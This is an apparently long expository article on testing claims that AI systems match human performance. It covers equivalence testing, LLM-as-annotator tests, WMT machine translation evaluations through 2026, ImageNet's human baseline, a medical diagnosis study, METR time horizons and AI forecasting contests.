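Automatic scoring is much cheaper per sentence, but it can also miss real differences between systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

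### Making equality the claim that needs proof

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would still count as equal. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and the data must be strong enough to reject it. A small or noisy study therefore can't support a claim of parity just by failing to find a difference.

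To test for equivalence, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a human lead larger than the margin and one to rule out a machine lead larger than the margin. With a 5% error limit for each test, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For the 189 ratings, that interval runs from 39.5% to 51.5%. With a margin of 5 points either side of 50%, it would have to lie between 45% and 55%, so the data do not establish equivalence.

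A non-inferiority test checks only whether the machine is worse by more than a set margin, which here means ruling out a human share of 55% or more. The interval for the 189 ratings stops at 51.5%, so the machine passes. This result favours the machine, but it is fragile. With the two dropped raters put back, the interval runs from 46.4% to 55.0%, right at the limit. A better statistical test also can't reveal errors that the design hides from raters. When raters saw whole articles, the interval ran from 52% to 65%, and the machine failed.

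Showing equivalence takes many ratings. Even if raters' true preferences were evenly split, establishing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power would take about 860 independent ratings, and a margin of 2 points would take more than 5,000. A very large study can find both a significant difference and equivalence. If 51% of 20,000 independent ratings favour the human translation, the human lead is statistically significant but well within a 5-point margin.

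A sign test discards ties, although they are the most direct evidence of equality. If raters call 90% of comparisons a tie and split the rest 60–40 in favor of the human translation, it wins 6% of all comparisons and the machine wins 4%. The human translation leads by only 2 percentage points overall, yet the split among untied ratings is well outside the margin. Läubli and colleagues had few ties (9% of these ratings), and counting each as half a vote for each side did not change which results were significant.

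### When can a model replace a human annotator?

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to label data or judge other models' answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether such a replacement is justified. At least three people label a set of items, and so does the model. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person's label or the model's agrees better with the labels of the others. The model's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score works the same way, so ties count for both. The null hypothesis is that the model is worse by at least a margin, ε:

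model's score ≤ person's score − ε

The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if the researcher can reject the null hypothesis for at least half of the people. As in the equivalence test, having too little data makes the model less likely to pass. GPT-4o had the same average score, 0.77, on two of the datasets. It passed on the one where each person had labelled about 640 items, but failed on the one where each had labelled about 82. The number of items is probably part of the reason, though the people's scores also matter.

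In many datasets, different people label different items. For these, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws several human labels per item, typically three, and replaces one with the model's. The null hypothesis is that this lowers agreement among the labels by at least the margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The team chose a non-inferiority test because an equivalence test would also fail a model that made the labels more consistent.

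Both tests measure agreement with people, not correctness. In the 2025 test, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score even when the majority is wrong. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could help a model pass by comparing it with careless annotators.

### Who sets the margin?

The choice of margin, ε, can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues tested four models with different margins, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and their labels are more reliable.

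Omar and colleagues tie the margin to human disagreement instead. By default, they let a model increase disagreement by at most 10%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model may lower human agreement of 0.9 by up to 0.01, and human agreement of 0.6 by up to 0.04. They chose 10% using simulations in which they knew whether the model was better or worse than the people.

A discount for cost makes sense when deciding whether to use a model, but not when claiming human parity. A machine's low price may justify accepting slightly worse translations, but it doesn't make them as good as human ones. Calderon and colleagues set the discount, ε, to zero when the question is whether a model outperforms people.

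A margin based on the differences between human translators can be far too generous if one of them is weak. Raters in the 2020 follow-up preferred one professional translation to another by 128 to 54, or 70% of untied ratings. A margin that wide would let a machine lose by almost 70 to 30 and still count as equal. It would be better to base the margin on the harm a difference would do, such as the cost to a publisher of correcting extra errors. Those who bear that cost are better placed to set the margin than the system's developers, and they should set it before anyone sees the results.

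### Why repeated ratings count for less

All of these calculations assume that ratings are independent, but ratings of the same article, or by the same person, tend to be alike. A rater who likes literal translations will favour the machine again and again. A common correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of ratings in each group (for example, a group could be all the ratings by one person), and ρ is the correlation between ratings in the same group. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision.

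Two people supplied the 189 ratings, about 95 each. If ρ, the correlation between ratings by the same person, were only 0.02, the design effect would be about 2.9, and the 189 ratings would be equivalent to about 66 independent ones. The 95% interval would widen to about 33% to 58%, and the machine would no longer pass the non-inferiority test. This value of ρ is an assumption, but it shows that even a slight correlation can change the result when a few people do all the rating.

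Microsoft's three pooled campaigns used the same 181 sentences and nearly the same raters. If we account only for the repeated sentences, the 1,629 ratings of each translation provide as much information as somewhere between 181 and 1,629 independent ratings. The shared raters and articles reduce that number further.

Treating such ratings as independent makes differences look more certain than they are, which makes a finding of parity less likely. But the rank-sum test also doesn't account for both translations coming from the same sentences. Comparing them sentence by sentence would remove the variation between easy and hard sentences, and would usually make a real difference easier to find. The paper mentions such a paired test when it defines parity, but its analysis used the unpaired one. These two problems bias the result in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which had the larger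 effect.

Mixed-effects models deal with both by estimating the average difference between the translations together with the variation between raters, sentences and articles. They can account for how harsh each rater is and how difficult each sentence is. They should also let the human translations' lead vary between raters and between sentences, or they may still overstate the certainty of the average difference. But two raters are too few for any model to show much about how raters in general differ.

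### Equal averages, different errors

Two translations can have the same average score but very different errors. Under MQM's usual weights, 25 minor errors and 5 major ones both carry a 25-point penalty. If each set is spread over 100 sentences, the averages are identical, and the translations could pass an equivalence test with enough data. Someone reading a news story might prefer the 5 major errors to the 25 minor ones, but a patient reading dosage instructions would not.

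A similar problem arose in experiments by Calderon and colleagues. Experts had rated the consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and gave 89% of them a 5. Mistral, a small open model, also gave mostly 5s and scored 0.87 on the alternative annotator test. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and scored around 0.45. Mistral passed, but a judge that gives almost every summary full marks may be useless for finding the few bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

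Testing severe errors separately avoids hiding them in an average, but it takes many more sentences. To distinguish a severe-error rate of 1% from one of 2% with 80% power, researchers need about 2,300 independent sentences from each translation. In a test of 200 sentences, they would expect about two severe errors in one translation and four in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse.

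## Did parity claims survive better tests?

Before its 2019 contest, WMT fixed one problem critics had found and part of another. All the source texts were now original writing, and raters scored each article's sentences in order. The human evaluation still produced three new claims: superhuman performance from English to German, where a system from Facebook's AI laboratory scored significantly higher than the human translation; parity for the laboratory's English-to-Russian system; and parity for several German-to-English systems.

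### The 2019 claims, re-tested

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested Facebook's systems in all three directions. WMT's raters had seen one sentence at a time, so they could have forgotten earlier details and had to judge a headline before reading the story. They also weren't translators. Crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgements, and machine translation researchers supplied the rest. Fewer than half of the crowd workers' judgements came from workers who had passed the quality checks.

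For the new test, Toral took the first 20 articles in each direction, a little over 300 sentences. Eight translators and six non-translators served as raters. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with advanced command of the source language. Raters saw each source sentence with its neighbouring sentences, had the whole original article in a separate file, and ranked the competing translations side by side. The table shows the results for the two directions from English.

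| Direction | Raters | Human better | Machine better | Tie | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 translators | 36.9% | 34.9% | 28.2% | No |
| English to German | 3 non-translators | 36.7% | 42.3% | 21.0% | No |
| English to Russian | 4 translators | 42.3% | 34.4% | 23.4% | Yes |
| English to Russian | 2 non-translators | 45.5% | 35.8% | 18.7% | Yes |

The English-to-German system was no longer superhuman, but it still matched human translators when translators judged translations of original texts in context. This parity claim survived the changes that critics had asked for, which makes it an important exception to the pattern of 2018.

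Parity here still meant only that nobody found a significant difference. The translators preferred the human version in 222 of 432 untied comparisons, or 51.4%. The 90% interval runs from 47.4% to 55.3%, so the result narrowly misses equivalence within 5 points of an even split. One of the two translators leaned towards the human version and the other towards the machine. Toral suspected that the human translation was not as good as it could have been. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors in translations from the next year's contest, every human English-to-German version beat every machine version.

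From English to Russian, the earlier finding of parity gave way to a human lead, with both translators and non-translators preferring the human version. Much of the translators' preference came from one person, who chose the human version in 114 of 178 untied comparisons. The other three favored it by 385 to 342, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The non-translators favored it by 275 to 216, which makes the human lead more convincing, but the test was small.

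### When raters work from a reference

For German to English, WMT had two human translations. It used one as the reference and entered the other in the contest alongside the machines. Raters scored each entry by comparing it with the reference, and the scores for the human entry and Facebook's output did not differ significantly.

This procedure can introduce reference bias, which rewards translations that resemble the reference and penalizes correct ones that don't. Toral used BLEU scores to see which of the three versions had the most similar wording.

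| Pair of translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Machine and reference | 35.9 |
| Machine and human entry | 26.5 |
| Reference and human entry | 21.9 |

The second translator's wording differed from the other two versions, so a rater who could see the reference would have found the machine's wording more familiar, even where both were correct. In the re-test, raters worked from the German and compared all three versions directly. Each cell gives the share of preferences for the first version, then for the second, and the rest were ties.

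| First version against second | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference against machine | 39%–40% | 42%–46% | 22%–59% |
| Human entry against machine | 46%–34% | 57%–35% | 19%–66% |
| Human entry against reference | 49%–35% | 56%–37% | 30%–40% |

The translators rated the machine level with the reference and clearly worse than the human entry, while the non-translator rated it better than both. The same machine output could therefore be judged equal to, worse than or better than human translation, depending on which human translation it was compared with and who judged it. The translators also rated the human entry above the reference, which means WMT had scored the human entry by its similarity to a translation they considered worse.

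Toral concludes that reference bias probably contributed to the 2019 verdict. The BLEU scores and the translators' rankings fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the re-test also changed the raters. The non-translator had no reference and still preferred the machine to the human entry by more than three to one. If many of WMT's raters had similar preferences, they could have produced a tie without any reference bias. Some earlier studies had found reference bias, and one had found none.

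Toral also asks whether non-translators notice a difference, which may matter more to most users of machine translation because they are not translators either. But an ordinary reader's preference is weak evidence that a translation has kept the original meaning. Someone who prefers the smoother of two translated contracts may not notice that it has changed an obligation.

### From first place to eighth

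WMT later included human translations in its MQM evaluations, in which raters mark individual errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results for 2022 to 2024. Where a row lists two ranks, the evaluation included two human translations.

| Year | Direction | Human rank | Human segments with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
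| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

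A human translation came first in five of the six directions in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The languages changed from year to year, so the overall count is hard to interpret. In English to German, the only direction included every year, the best human translation came first in 2022 and 2023 but sixth in 2024.

Worse human translations probably don't explain the whole drop. The human English-to-Spanish translation came eighth, although only 18.6% of its segments had errors, the lowest share in the table. The 2022 English-to-Chinese translation came first with errors in 86.2% of its segments. Raters in different evaluations are not equally strict, so comparing these percentages doesn't show which translator was better. But a translation with few marked errors can finish eighth only if several machine translations had fewer or less serious ones.

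First place is also a demanding standard, because a translation can miss it by a tiny margin. WMT's main evaluation in 2024 used ESA and put systems that did not differ significantly in the same cluster. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the top cluster in 7 of 11 translation directions. The two counts are compatible because they use different languages and different definitions of winning.

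### Fifteen verdicts in 2025

In 2025, WMT used harder texts, and human translations reached the top cluster in 6 of the 15 language directions that included them. The table compares each with the highest-scoring machine, using results from Kocmi and colleagues. Scores are out of 100, except for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, which use MQM penalties, where closer to zero is better.

| Direction | Raters | Human | Best machine | Verdict |
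|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Professionals | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human better |
| English to Estonian | Professionals | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human better |
| English to Japanese | Professionals | 89.2 | 85.8 | Human better |
| Japanese to Chinese | Professionals | −3.5 | −4.4 | Human better |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Paid crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | Human better |
| English to Korean | Professionals | −1.9 | −2.5 | Parity |
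| English to Chinese | Professionals | 82.1 | 88.4 | Machine better |
| English to Czech | University | 84.5 | 88.7 | Machine better |
| Czech to German | University | 82.8 | 90.7 | Machine better |
| Czech to Ukrainian | University | 90.1 | 92.9 | Machine better |
| English to Ukrainian | Paid crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | Machine better |
| English to Russian | Paid crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | Machine better |
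| English to Serbian | Paid crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | Machine better |
| English to Bhojpuri | Paid crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | Machine better |
| English to Maasai | Paid crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | Machine better |

The machine beat the commissioned translation in nine directions and tied with it in one. The win in Maasai means little because both translations were practically unusable. The other eight wins include large languages such as Chinese, German and Russian, and the leads are mostly between 2 and 8 points.

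Choosing the best of many machines gives the machines an advantage, since the winner may have been lucky, but luck can't account for most of these results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had the highest score in eight of the nine directions. In the ninth, English to Chinese, ten different machines scored higher than the human translation.

### Better machines, weaker translations or different tastes?

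Kocmi and colleagues attribute the human losses to the difficulty of translation, but add that they may also reflect the raters' preferences in style and wording. Their data give some support to the second explanation.

Professional translators or linguists judged six of the 15 translation directions, and the human translation reached the top cluster in five of them. University annotators (including researchers and students) and paid bilingual crowd workers judged the other nine, and the human translation reached the top cluster in only one. If the type of rater made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time.

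But the two groups judged different languages. Professionals judged Icelandic and Estonian, which have less text for training machines, so human translators might have won in those languages regardless of who rated them. Professionals also judged Japanese, where the human translation led by 3.4 points, and Chinese, where it trailed by 6.3 points. A better test would have both groups judge the same translations, as Freitag and colleagues did for the 2020 contest.

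Some of the verdicts also depend on very few raters. Kocmi and colleagues list 40 for English to Japanese and 39 for English to Chinese, but two for English to Ukrainian and only one each for English to Czech and Czech to German. The Ukrainian raters averaged 23 seconds per segment, compared with 96 for the Chinese raters. Raters who spend only 23 seconds on a segment may well miss errors that would have changed a 3-point gap. The Chinese result is the strongest evidence for the machines, because many experienced raters spent longer on each segment and still preferred the machine translations.

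A re-evaluation of the Serbian translations gives a rough idea of how much careless rating can matter. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator re-marked 40 documents, each in nine versions. The original raters had overlooked words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. In the new evaluation, the human translation was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese system Shy-hunyuan-MT, both of which had scored higher before. Gemini still had clearly fewer errors and a higher score than the human translation. Closer reading narrowed the machine advantage without removing it, but one person's marks aren't conclusive.

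The researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a machine in the middle of the official ranking, had the highest share, 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. The human translator was therefore no longer the only one that did well at idiomatic phrasing.

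Differences in the quality of the human translations also explain some of the results. In 2025, different sponsors paid for different languages, and several agencies did the translations. Before the human evaluation, the organisers had two AI models score the human translations, and the Russian one received the lowest average, 69.7 out of 100. Human raters gave it a similar score of 70.5, almost 13 points behind Gemini, so the Russian result may be due as much to a weak human translation as to strong machine translation.

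The AI scores are unreliable in some languages. The Icelandic translation had the second-lowest AI score, although human raters placed it far ahead of every machine. One of the two models had not been built to support Icelandic. The Ukrainian translation from English had the highest AI score, 84.0, but still lost to three machines by 2 to 3 points.

The Czech results are also hard to blame on poor conditions for the translators. For speech, the machines received the videos and automatic transcripts containing errors, while the people translating from Czech into German and Ukrainian worked from transcripts corrected against the videos. These translators had a better source text for that part but still lost overall in both languages.

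The best machine translation systems of 2025 matched or beat the translations that WMT could buy from agencies for news, social media posts and transcribed speech in many of the languages it tested. Better machines are probably the main reason, because human translators lost even in some languages where their translations were good, and in Chinese they lost when a large panel of professional raters judged the work. The evidence is weaker for languages with few or hurried raters.

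However, an agency's translation of a news article is not the highest standard of human work. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations may contain errors and do not always get the revision that a sworn translation or a published novel would. A court or public office accepts a sworn translation as official, so a mistake can have legal consequences. Beating WMT's translators does not show that a machine can beat a translator and reviser preparing such a document.

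The top-scoring translations of 2025 generally did best on fiction. Kocmi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that the organisers had not selected these texts for difficulty and that the raters were looking for errors. An error-free literary translation can score highly even if it fails to capture the author's voice or gives the reader little pleasure. A translator who departs from the original to reproduce a joke may lose points, while accurate but flat prose is less likely to be penalised. Counting errors does not measure whether readers of a whole novel would prefer the human version.

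### First again in 2026, in a few languages

The 2026 results seem at first to reverse the trend. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) recalculated the human scores from WMT's public data for 16 translation directions, and human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries.

Raters scored different entries on different texts, so the ranking is not a like-for-like comparison. Human translations of any kind were available in only six of the 16 translation directions. Those made from scratch were mainly into Icelandic and Estonian, with fewer from Czech to German. Icelandic and Estonian are two of the languages in which human translators won outright in 2025. First place in 2026 therefore doesn't show that human translators have overtaken machines again in Chinese or Russian.

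Kanojia and colleagues entered a machine translation that automatic metrics had selected from the output of seven models, and it provides a baseline for roughly estimating the human lead. Human translation from scratch beat this baseline by 5.7 points on the same segments. Six of the strongest machine systems beat it by an average of 3.2 points in Estonian, 3.4 in Icelandic and 6.2 from Czech to German. Weighting these gaps by the number of segments puts the human translators about 2 points ahead of the average of the six systems across the three directions. The two comparisons did not use exactly the same segments, and the best single machine may have been closer to the human translators.

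WMT's 2026 data also include post-edited machine translations, whose rank depends on how the same ratings are averaged. Post-editing comes eighth, behind six machine systems, if every segment counts equally, but second if every document does. A spoken document was a single segment, while a software document could have as many as 37, so counting documents equally gives speech much more weight. That favors post-editing, which scored 83.4 on speech and 79.7 on everything else, while speech was hard for many machine systems. WMT does not specify in its data release which average is official.

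An AI judge ranked post-edited human translations far above those written from scratch. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to mark errors in the entries, without giving it reference translations. Post-edited translations finished first or second in every direction, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations from scratch. In Czech to German, where both were available, the judge ranked the post-edited version first and the one from scratch 15th.

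Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The post-edited versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have been more lenient in scoring translations that stay close to the original's structure, as corrected machine output usually does. The human scores support the second explanation, since translation from scratch ranked above post-editing under both averaging methods. The errors marked by human raters also support it. Translations from scratch had more errors per segment (1.22 against 0.81) but slightly fewer major ones (0.30 against 0.36), so a judge that penalises every small departure could score the post-edited version higher even if it misleads readers a little more often. These averages come from partly different texts, so the evidence is only suggestive.

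The contest is producing fewer human translations made without machine help, which leaves parity tests with fewer to use. In its plans for the year, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit machine output and said that many translation directions would have no human reference at all.

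## Who stands for "human level" in other AI tests?

WMT compares machine translations with translations bought from agencies. In other AI tests, the human score may come from one researcher, or from doctors who were not allowed to look anything up, so beating it means something different in each test.

### One researcher's error rate

For years, the best-known human score in AI was a 5.1% error rate on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was wrong if none matched the official label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the contest, measured the human error rate in 2014. The 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. A second person practised less and did much worse. GoogLeNet, in the last column, was Google's winning entry in 2014.

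| Annotator | Practice images | Test images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet made more errors than the first annotator but half as many as the second. In early 2015, a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and called it the first to surpass human-level performance in this contest. That rate is 0.16 percentage points lower than the first annotator's. But with only 1,500 images, the 95% interval for that annotator's error rate runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so chance could easily account for the difference. The interval also doesn't account for differences between people, and two annotators are too few to estimate them.

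By 2017 the winning system's error rate was below 3%, so machines had overtaken the first annotator at this task. This does not show that they could see as well as people, because many of the annotator's errors reflected gaps in knowledge rather than poor eyesight. These included confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and not knowing that a category was on the list.

### A scale for the whole population

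Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare machines with everyone alive instead of a few convenient volunteers. They would rate each test question by the share of the world's population that could answer it:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

If the base, *B*, is 10, one person in 10 can answer a level-1 question and one in 1,000 can answer a level-3 question. A system that reliably answers level-3 reasoning questions can then do something that only one person in 1,000 can.

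Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the team started from published results from five sets of tests. These include TIMSS, an international school assessment, and ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests. For each question, they told language models who had taken the test and how many had answered correctly, and asked the models to estimate the success rate for the world's population. The models had to allow for differences in age and schooling, and for what adults forget after leaving school.

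To check the method, the team gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger test-takers, and had them predict the results of the full sample. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when the team used the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions also had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates, compared with 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions worse. Even the good ICAR result covers only the step from some test-takers to all test-takers. The much larger step to people who have never sat such a test can't be checked this way, because the correct answer isn't known.

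The team also found that the same level on its existing scales meant different things for different abilities. It estimated a base of about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for the volume of material in a task. On these estimates, about one person in 130 can answer a level-3 knowledge question, but only one in 33,000 can handle level 3 for volume. If the estimates are accurate, such scales could support a claim that a system does what a given share of humanity can do, but for now they rest largely on language models' estimates about people.

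*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, uses a narrower population that researchers could test. It recommends giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to the machine and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms.

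This would support a precise claim, such as "better than 80% of these adults at this kind of task". But such a claim would be nearly useless for skilled work, because a system could beat 99% of adults at diagnosing rare diseases and still be worse than most doctors.

### Doctors who could not look anything up

Giving people and machines the same tools can also take away things people rely on at work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues on Microsoft's medical AI team tested physicians and AI systems on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with access to the full case file supplied the findings. A second model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

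Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In the results below, MAI-DxO runs on OpenAI's o3, and the costs are estimates for visits and tests.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
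| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO at its most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56, so scoring them on all 304 did not favour them. Most of the 56 were too recent to have been in the models' training data, so memory of the published answers is unlikely to explain the result.

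The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, mainly because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Search engines may also show AI-written summaries, and the team wanted to measure what the physicians could do without AI.

Critics objected that doctors look things up and consult colleagues, especially on hard cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they recruited only generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The physicians had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They might be more thorough with real patients.

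Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, note that bold claims about AI being better than doctors have been built on the study by Nori and colleagues, and say that which of the two is better is the wrong question. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital team. The AI system in their study already had a simulated panel, while each physician worked alone.

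The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO solves hard published cases far more often than generalists working alone from memory. Doubling the physicians' average accuracy would still leave it below 40%, and the best of the 21 reached only 41%, so reference books alone might not have closed the gap. But the study can't show that MAI-DxO is better than doctors as they normally work, because it didn't test specialists, or generalists with access to books and colleagues. It also included no healthy patients, so it can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

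An offline library of textbooks and guidelines would have given the physicians much of what they normally use without letting them look up the published cases. The team could also have used unpublished cases, whose answers no search would find.

### Two hours or thirty-two

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench. It compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and compared the agents' and experts' scores for different amounts of working time.

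| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | Experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents wrote and tested code much faster, but the experts gained more from extra time. The 32 hours were spread over several attempts, and only the best one counted, so this was not a test of one person working for 32 hours.

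A researcher who had ended the test after two hours could have called the agents superhuman. That would have been true for two-hour tasks, but it would not have shown that agents could replace an engineer who had a week. Models do much better in METR's more recent results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

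### How often does it have to succeed?

METR also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks on which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

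A model's 80% time horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR gives both in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The same model could be said to handle two-hour tasks or 25-minute tasks, depending on how much failure a user can accept.

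METR's curve assumes that dividing the task length by a given number always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 137 minutes to 25 divides the length by about 5.5 and raises GPT-5's odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Dividing by 5.5 again gives odds of 16:1, or a 94% chance of success, for tasks of about four and a half minutes.

That last step may be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without this assumption and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. If so, GPT-5 would do only a little better on five-minute tasks than on 25-minute ones. Growth from 3 minutes to 30 would also have been a much easier step than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

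A time horizon also depends on whose time METR measured. Slow workers make a task look longer, which lengthens the horizon of any model that can do it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. METR's usual method also averages only the successful human attempts, and counting the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed of progress is more certain, because the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the results.

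Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured.

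METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

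These results support the claim that the best public models can complete about half of a set of checkable tasks that would take a skilled person around a day of continuous work, but not that a company could rely on them for any day-long job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may arise because the extrapolated horizons are inferred from the models' general benchmark scores. But Naam argues that real work is messier than a benchmark, which fits METR's own finding about judgement.

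### The best forecaster or the best team?

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. It was the first time an AI had won. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, when a bot was first but people were second and third.

Winning the Cup shows that the best AI entries beat every person who entered that season. It doesn't show that AI forecasts better than a group of the best human forecasters working as a team. Pooling forecasts cancels some of the individual errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, then

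error variance of the average = error variance of one forecaster × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*)

Averaging ten forecasters removes 72% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only 18% if the correlation is 0.8. A team whose members think differently can therefore be much harder to beat than any of its members.

Metaculus runs a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season, in points per question:

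| Season | Professionals' lead | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

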